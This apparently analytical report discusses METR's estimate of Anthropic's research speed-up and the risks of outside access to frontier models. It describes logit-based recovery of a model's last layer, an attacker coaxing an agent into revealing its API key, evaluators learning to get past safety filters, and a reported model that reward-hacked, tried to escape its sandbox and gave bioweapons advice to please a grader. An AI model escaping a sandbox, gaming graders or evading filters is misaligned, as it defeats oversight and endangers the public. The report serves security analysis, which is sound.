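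METR published its conclusions on November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported the finding as a doubling in how fast Anthropic develops its systems, but METR was uncertain how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

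### How METR estimated the change in speed

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

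score = a + b₁t before the break

score = a + b₁t* + b₂(t − t*) after it

Here t* is the date of the break, and b₂/b₁ is the speed-up. In its main analysis, METR put the break in October 2025 and the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate.

The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. Other assumptions, such as those about how difficulty varies among the tasks, gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The ratio also depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an old rate of about 15. If that was a slow period for Anthropic and its normal rate was 20, the ratio would fall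 to 1.45.

METR got a ratio of only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower on this index than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible | METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks |
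| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other assumptions |
| 1.4 times | Growth when the analysis includes all developers |
| About 12 times | Staff members' estimates of their own speed-up |

Unreleased models helped distinguish a lasting speed-up in progress from a one-time jump. With only public models, a forecaster could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz had always doubted this reading but thought it valid. Under it, the six months after the jump should add about 8 points, compared with about 15 at the new rate of 29 points a year. The 90% interval for a single model on Epoch AI's public index can be more than 6 points wide, so one or two later models might not settle the question. Anthropic's unreleased models provided more data points after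 the jump and made a lasting change look more likely. They also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model.

The two explanations can be combined. dprkay refitted the graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. If that fit is right, the lasting speed-up is real but smaller than METR's main figure.

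METR also knew when most of Anthropic's employees first got access to each model. Release dates can distort a trend if the delay before release changes. Suppose a company gives its staff two models a year apart, and the second scores 29 points higher. If the company releases the first after one month and the second after four, outsiders will see 29 points of progress in 15 months, or about 23 a year. They will underestimate the company's speed by a fifth, even if they measure both models perfectly.

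### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress really had doubled, an 80% share would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considered the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

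In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls conducted with emoji reactions, staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Even accurate estimates would measure how fast people work rather than how fast research progresses, since experiments still have to wait for computing power.

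AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but published no forecasts of its own.

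Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check the AECI figures much more easily than the explanation for them. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive.

Outsiders already had some evidence that Anthropic was speeding up. One piece was Kwa's July estimate of researchers' output, based on the company's code figures, although others at METR disagreed with it. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz therefore thought METR's result should have surprised few people. Yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

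Anyone who trusted Anthropic's figures could work out roughly how large the speed-up was. With inside access, METR could also test whether the speed-up was lasting, rule out faster growth in training compute as its explanation, and form a view of AI's role in it.

METR could also see where a public statement was less accurate than the private one behind it. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up research substantially, but had not doubled its speed. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private report's leading indicators.

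A forecaster who took the public wording literally might have entered 1.5, or even 1.2, in a forecasting model. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Did reinforcement learning arrive late at Anthropic?

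nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, rests on public ECI scores. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's rate roughly doubled, so it was also faster afterwards. OpenAI's models defined the industry's frontier for a while after its doubling, and Anthropic took the lead after its own.

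Each company's pace of progress doubled only once. The frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the whole industry had doubled its pace twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why coding agents should get the credit for Anthropic's, which looks so similar.

Combining companies' revenue can make growth appear to accelerate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, which would happen even if neither company's growth rate changed.

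METR's finding about compute doesn't clearly rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic could have moved computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning without growing its total any faster. METR saw how much computing went to each area and could look for such a shift, but the public can't. The fact that Anthropic's faster trend has lasted also does little to settle the question, because OpenAI's faster trend lasted too.

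nostalgebraist's explanation has a timing problem. Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, about eight months before the break in its trend, so the large gains would have to have come only when Anthropic later expanded its reasoning training. That is possible, since OpenAI's early reasoning models also improved a great deal with more training.

METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right. METR thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. But if AI accounted for 80% of a similar speed-up a year later, the gains from reinforcement learning must have faded and AI's contribution must have grown to replace them. The public scores are too noisy to show whether this happened.

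The two explanations differ more in what they predict. If the change was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the present rate or more slowly. If AI assistance is the main cause and continues to improve, the rate should rise again. An increase from 29 to 45 points a year, for example, would be hard to explain by a 2025 change in training. A similar second increase at OpenAI, which has already had its gain from reasoning models, would also be evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation.

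### What the assessment changed in outside forecasts

In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. The argument starts from effective compute, which grows through more training compute and through better methods. If growth in compute stays the same, growth in methods has to make up the whole difference:

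required speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth in compute / growth from methods)

The growth rates are logarithmic. If compute and methods contributed equally before, methods now have to improve three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much as methods, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's part in it.

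Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the amount of work, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra took this into account and estimated that roughly 10 times as much work would be needed, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

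This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because the result depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing matter equally. Under that assumption, researchers would have to do about 6 times as much work for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. They would have to do 4 times as much if progress rose with the two-thirds power of work, and almost 16 times as much if it rose with the one-third power. A forecaster with Anthropic's records of experiments and staff time could try to estimate the exponent directly.

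Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own safety policy, though Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automating research must plausibly be one of the reasons. Cotra also thought the findings implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

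Tom Davidson also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over all AI research. He divides the feedback loop into three steps and updates on each separately.

In the first step, more capable AI leads to more research work. A moderate rise in ECI scores had produced a large increase in useful work, so Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he did before. In the second, more work leads to more total research effort, which also depends on compute. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which contradicts the strictest theories about compute as a bottleneck. But a shortage of compute could still hold research back later. Some new methods may also appear only in larger training runs, although METR found no coming bottleneck, which is some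 evidence against this.

The third step is from more research effort to more capable AI. Davidson made only a small update on this step, because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find. Here nostalgebraist's argument would change the forecast. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should update less on the first step and more on the third, since something must have made progress faster. Either way, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if no further acceleration follows.

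## Can outside access leak model weights or trade secrets?

A company that lets outsiders use its models or read its records faces four risks. Someone could copy the weights and run the model without having paid to train it. Someone could work out details of the model's design from its outputs. A rival could train its own model on those outputs, a practice called distillation. And an outsider could reveal the company's plans or methods, such as the size of its next training run. Losing the weights would be the worst, because whoever has them has the whole model, but forecasters can do most of their work without access to the weights.

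| Access | What the company could lose | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API access | Answers for distillation | Named accounts, spending limits, checks for unusual use |
| Token probabilities | Design details, and better material for distillation | Return only the probability of the text the forecaster is scoring |
| Activations | Design details, perhaps parts of the weights | Run the forecaster's code on the company's servers and return only scores |
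| Fine-tuning | Little more than with API access, if the altered weights stay on the servers | Never release the altered weights |
| Checkpoints | The weights, if the company sends files | Let forecasters query each checkpoint by name |
| Loss curves and compute logs | Plans and methods | Totals, rounded figures, reading on site |
| Work inside the company | Plans, methods and staff passwords | Vetting, company equipment, review before publication |

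### Why token probabilities reveal a model's width

In its last step, a language model turns a short list of internal numbers into one logit for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W·h

Here h is the internal list, z is the list of logits, and W is a table of weights. The length of h is the model's width, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. A model with a width of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes all 100,000 logits from only 4,000 numbers. If someone collects the full logits for 5,000 prompts, only 4,000 of those lists will be independent, and the other 1,000 will be combinations of them. Counting the independent lists therefore gives the width, and the lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

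In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the API for under $20. They confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder.

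Recovering a model's last layer is very far from stealing the whole model. According to the dimensions OpenAI published, GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257, so its last layer holds about 618 million weights, or 0.35% of the model's 175 billion. The attack does not recover the other layers, which perform nearly all of the model's computation.

A rival who learned a model's width would mostly gain a clue about its size. A model built like GPT-3 has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the rival would still have to guess the number of layers. Forecasters need some of the information that companies protect as trade secrets, including this clue, because they can use the number of parameters to estimate training compute.

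Forecasters can measure a model's loss without receiving full lists of logits. They need only the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, or the company could calculate the loss itself and return one number per text. Scoring a multiple-choice test requires only a few probabilities per question. Either would give an attacker much less to work with than logits for the whole vocabulary.

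Sharing raw activations is riskier because they can reveal a model's weights. Suppose one step inside a model multiplies its input by a table of weights. Anyone who can read the step's inputs and outputs can work out the weights from about as many examples as there are numbers in each input. Other steps in real models make this harder, but a company still has good reason to return only a probe's score and keep the activations on its servers.

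### Do evaluators' accounts add to the risk of distillation?

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that Moonshot AI took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

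The agencies describe fake accounts, single accounts used from many addresses, resellers that remove identifying details, and a grey market of proxy services. The Next Web's account of these routes doesn't include evaluators. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, before the advisory was issued.

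A full time-horizon test generates perhaps 50 billion tokens of text that a rival could use. The rival could buy as many for about $100,000 without deceiving or stealing from an evaluator, so for released models, evaluators' accounts add very little to the risk that paying customers already create.

Deeper access is a greater concern. The agencies describe prompts that get a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which suggests that distillers badly want the hidden chain of thought. Some evaluators receive that reasoning in full, so an archive of their transcripts could be much more useful to distillers than the same number of ordinary answers. Token probabilities would also help, because a rival's model learns more from each query if it is trained on the probabilities of alternative tokens as well as the answer itself.

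One proposed defence against distillation could distort forecasts. The agencies suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. A forecaster who sends thousands of automated requests looks a lot like a distiller. If a company secretly made the answers worse, the forecaster would measure weaker performance and have no way to know why. Registering with the company as a researcher should prevent this, but then the company knows who is testing its model.

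### What has actually leaked?

The closest thing to a leak through outside research came in February 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attribute this to human and technical errors and inadequate protection in their RUSI report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Meta had sent out copies of the weights, which structured access is designed to avoid.

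The other cases Hurel and colleagues collected didn't involve evaluators. A contractor working on Anthropic's models left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone. Hackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take its customers' data. Employees can also take secrets. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

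Evaluators have had security failures of their own. METR (2026) disclosed two in August 2026. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and got it. The key gave access only to public models, but over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR.

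METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often trigger errors. The key also had no spending limit. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the stolen credits would buy 300 billion tokens. That is enough for a very large distillation campaign, though METR reports no sign that the thief ran one. Evaluators' accounts can therefore add to the risk even without special access, if companies exempt them from the limits customers face.

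The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers tried stolen passwords, scanned new services and sent staff phishing messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database accessible through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or reached any private data.

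METR has since hired a security lead, put its public services on separate systems and increased its use of outside security consultants. A single researcher or a small forecasting group would struggle to pay for these measures. METR also holds information from several competing companies, so one successful attack could expose information from all of them.

AI companies have similar weak points. In 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

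In none of these cases did an independent evaluator leak a closed model's weights or a company's trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues also consider such leaks unlikely. But the record is weak evidence about deeper kinds of access, because hardly any evaluators have had them and companies disclose few incidents. It is better evidence about how a leak would probably start. The attackers in these cases exploited stolen keys, faulty login checks and suppliers' software, and none of them calculated weights from a model's logits.

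### The RUSI risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. The ratings came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. The table below gives the ratings for four of the risks. "Model theft" includes distillation, and "reconstruction" means learning enough about a company's methods to build a similar model. A dash means they gave no rating.

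| Access | Model theft | Reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs, including logits | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | High | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium |
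| Tools and connected software | – | – | – | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access, not that a leak is likely. The ratings also don't distinguish between very different requests. "Reading the internals" covers both a few selected activations and the full weights, so the high rating for theft is weak evidence of the risk from a forecaster who receives only probe scores.

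Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project. The matrix also has flaws. For example, its cell for tools and stolen credentials is empty, although an earlier table in the report links the two. The report divides responsibility for the safeguards between companies and evaluators but doesn't estimate what the safeguards would cost.

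Forecasters would have trouble with some of the recommended safeguards, which suit evaluators who test one model and leave. Hurel and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, and a ban on logging answers in a way that would allow distillation. They also consider long-term access a risk, because someone could gradually extract more information. A forecaster needs to compare models over several years, and may have to regrade old transcripts when a test changes. The company could store the transcripts and old models itself and renew the forecaster's access each year, but the forecaster would depend on the company to keep them.

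The matrix also lists test results as a medium risk for reconstruction, because they reveal how a company's models are developing. Forecasters want that same information, so no safeguard can remove the risk completely without making the results useless to them.

### How secure enclaves work

If a model stays on the company's computers, outsiders can't easily copy it. But the forecaster's test questions then pass through those computers in readable form and could end up in the next model's training data. This is a bigger problem for forecasters than for one-time evaluators, because forecasters need to use the same questions for years.

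A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use one without showing each other their secrets:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
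3. The enclave computes a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a key derived from the secret number. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
4. The company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

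Either side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations that can't send data out of the enclave.

Google DeepMind tried this in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August. AVERI supplied unused safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The test itself took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

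AVERI still had to trust Google in some ways. Google used some private code that AVERI couldn't inspect, because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. These gaps could have exposed AVERI's questions to Google, but they didn't put Google's weights at risk, because Google already had them. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a company can protect its model than that an evaluator can keep its test private.

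Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer worked with the cloud provider, the protection would fail.

Trask and colleagues say the enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it in the trial. They found the main obstacle was the human work of agreeing on contracts and reviewing code. The trial used a single Nvidia H100, while the largest models need many chips working together.

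### What does it cost to look inside a model in an enclave?

The Google trial gave evaluators only the model's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested deeper access in an enclave provided by the company Tinfoil. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's blog, reports that ordinary use of the model took 6.7% longer in the enclave than outside it. With a tool that recorded activations, it took 33.4% longer.

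Most of the gap arises because the activation tool prevents the model from running in the usual way. Normally the processor records a long sequence of instructions once, and the graphics chips replay it for each token. The tool can't work during a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-designed tool to narrow the gap.

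These percentages exclude the slowdown from the tool itself. For another model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, while a run that recorded activations took 1.567 seconds outside the enclave and 2.168 seconds inside it. A forecaster recording activations inside an enclave would therefore wait nearly five times as long as for an ordinary run, mostly because of the tool.

GLM-5.1's weights are public, so Pour Demain's test had no secret model to protect. Google's trial used a secret model but gave no access to its internals. Neither project tested access to a secret model's internals, which would matter most to a forecaster who wants activations from a closed frontier model.

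### The design presented at ICML 2026

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes providing that combination by running the model in a secure enclave. A standard interface would let evaluators study the model's internal computations without seeing the weights, and an export system would limit what could leave the enclave. The paper describes three setups that divide trust differently between the parties. Pour Demain has a similar design that would let evaluators record activations, steer the model and compute some gradients.

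Limiting how much data can leave the system each day can protect the weights because they are so large. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, so copying them at 100 megabytes a day would take about 27 years. The same limit would leave room for a million probe scores, which take up only 4 megabytes at four bytes each. But exporting raw activations would quickly reach it. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, recording one two-byte value per dimension in each layer takes 2 megabytes per token, so 50 tokens would use up the day's limit.

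Small secrets would still get through a limit on the size of exported results. The width of a model fits in two bytes, and a new training method might fit in a paragraph. Someone therefore has to check what the results reveal as well as how large they are. If that person works for the company, the company could use the check to hold back results it dislikes.

The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface for studying models still needs to be built and tested. The paper calls for a small pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the same general gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those that companies have put in place.

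### Protecting plans and methods

An enclave can't protect what a forecaster learns from reading a compute log or talking to staff. For this kind of access, Charnock and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and records of which files a visitor opened. They also warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

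METR has a system for preventing leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's software. METR checks the backgrounds of new staff, trains them with mock questions designed to draw out secrets, and logs slips and near misses.

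These rules limit how much one careless or dishonest person can reveal, but they also keep colleagues from checking each other's work. A METR researcher studying trends across companies might not be able to see any company's newest results.

METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting secrets in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model, which helps people work out by elimination which models it does have access to. It also includes forecasting on public prediction markets on subjects staff may have inside knowledge of.

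Unlike other outsiders with access, forecasters can leak a company's secrets through their predictions. Suppose a forecaster known to be working inside one company suddenly raises their prediction for next year's best ECI score from 180 to 200. Readers could guess that the company has a much stronger model, even if the forecaster gives no reasons. METR tells its staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information alone. A forecaster who follows that rule can't publish a forecast that uses what they learned inside until the company agrees or the information becomes public.

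## Can outside access spread dangerous knowledge?

An outsider could learn from a model's answers how to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, and could spread that knowledge through leaked test materials or even a published forecast. The spread of such knowledge could hurt anyone, whereas a leaked trade secret mostly hurts the company that loses it.

### What models, tests and forecasts reveal

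How much dangerous knowledge an evaluator can get from a model depends largely on the model's safeguards. Through the ordinary API, evaluators get the same refusals as any customer, so testing a released model this way adds almost no risk. A helpful-only model may give them all the information it has on a dangerous subject.

Test materials can be dangerous even without access to a model. The questions show which steps experts consider hard, and the marking scheme contains the answers. Transcripts may contain complete solutions and failed attempts.

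Forecasters can fit a trend from scores alone, so whoever holds the questions could run the test and return only a pass rate for each model. But forecasters also want to know why a model failed, since a refusal, a broken task and a real lack of ability have very different implications for the next model. A vetted reviewer could read a sample of transcripts and report how often each cause occurred.

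A forecast reveals much less dangerous knowledge if it gives only a capability level and a date. An attacker who reads that a model will match specialists at laboratory troubleshooting by the end of 2027 learns roughly when to try, but not what to ask. The forecast would help the attacker more if it named the model, the step where the model used to fail and the prompts that got it past that step. But a capability claim is hard to interpret without its elicitation method, so forecasters could publish the token budget and the kinds of tools used, and show the prompts only to vetted reviewers.

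### Why the most useful access is the easiest to misuse

To find the most a model can do, an evaluator uses a helpful-only version and turns off the safety filters. A criminal would want the same access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

Unfiltered fine-tuning adds to the danger because an evaluator could use it to teach the model skills it lacks. The evaluator would also learn which training examples work and could reuse them on other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters will learn how to get around the filters, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

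Training on harmless subjects can have dangerous effects too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox (the closed-off computing environment for the test) and was willing to give bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader. A forecaster who trained a model on badly graded programming tasks might accidentally produce similar behavior, so filtering dangerous subjects out of the training examples isn't enough to make fine-tuning safe.

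Hurel and colleagues include safety bypass and model manipulation among their seven categories of risk, and treat weaponisation as a possible result. But a dangerous answer from a model is not enough for an attack, which also takes intent and often materials and practical skill.

### How does this compare with open-weight models?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it in private so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. An evaluator's access to a closed model therefore adds risk mainly where that model is more capable than the best open ones. If open models take six months to catch up, most of the added risk lasts about six months. The company can also record every query and cut off the evaluator's access.

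The risk is greatest when a closed model has just gained a dangerous skill that no open model has, which is also when evaluators most want to test it. For older models, the added risk may be close to zero. Two models with the same general ability can still differ on a dangerous subject, particularly if one developer left that subject out of the training data, so a company should compare its model with open models on each dangerous subject.

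Once open models have matched a company's older models, the company could give forecasters "helpful-only" versions of them, which are trained not to refuse requests. Forecasters need a series of models anyway, and they could use these to estimate how much refusals lower the newest model's score. If refusals had lowered the scores of four older models by 8 to 12 points, a forecaster could add about 10 points to the newest model's ordinary score. That correction would be too small if the company had since tightened its filters, but the company could say whether it had without sharing a helpful-only version of the newest model.

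### Who tests for biological and hacking skills?

Government bodies and specialist groups share this work, with some overlap. AISI argues that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in assessing national security risks. They can presumably compare a model's answers with secret information that private groups can't see. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and since 2025 it has concentrated on national security, according to Hurel and colleagues.

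Irregular, a private group, specialises in hacking tests. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Testers aren't strictly divided by subject, since AISI has tested models on both biology and hacking.

AISI has often withheld the details of its results. An older profile, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that AISI had tested 22 anonymised models but published only two detailed evaluations. It had found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and carry out illicit tasks, and every model was vulnerable. A forecaster could conclude that safeguards were weak across the industry, but couldn't fit a trend without knowing which results came from which model, and when.

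Anthropic shows some safety information only to outside evaluators, partly because it could help malicious actors.

### A capability announced without its methods

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They haven't published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

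| Forecaster's question | What the statement supports |
|---|---|
| Did the ability exist by December 2026? | Very probably, at two companies |
| When did it first appear? | Some time in "recent months" |
| How much of the work did the models do? | Unknown |
| How many attempts did it take, and how much computing? | Unknown |
| How serious are the weaknesses? | No immediate threat to the public, but serious enough for both companies to hurry their own switch to newer cryptography |
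| Could released models find them? | Unknown, though both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial models |

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) infers that a collapse of cryptography isn't imminent. The companies' schedules fit this reading. Both moved their planned switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, and they would probably have set earlier dates if they expected attacks within weeks.

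Two companies made such discoveries within months, which also suggests that the ability came with generally stronger models and that a third company with similar models could do the same. But outsiders can't tell whether the two companies found the same weakness, or how many algorithms they tested without success. Finding one weakness after testing a hundred algorithms would imply much less ability than finding one after testing two.

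Even an announcement this vague reveals some information. The companies say the newer standards use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses, which narrows the search for anyone trying to find them. Knowing that the weaknesses exist may also encourage people to look. The companies needed to say this much to explain why others should switch to the newer standards.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when the affected algorithms were not in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. Subtler results often need human experts to check them, even when they come with a computer-checked proof.

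Outsiders can't make such checks on the December findings. A company can prove that a practical attack works without revealing the method, by recovering a secret key that an outsider has made for the test. This wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to run.

Forecasters without inside access could at least have seen the direction of progress. Three months before the announcement, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break the public-key encryption that protects messages and web browsing. Inside access might have shown forecasters how close this was, but they would probably have had to keep it secret.

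### Goldwasser's argument against slowing the research

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for care in disclosing discoveries but against slowing the research that produces them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She gave two main reasons. First, people trust cryptographic systems because experts have spent decades trying to break them, so a system that nobody attacks hasn't earned that trust. Second, mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few AI companies, so if legitimate researchers slow down, their adversaries may find the weaknesses first.

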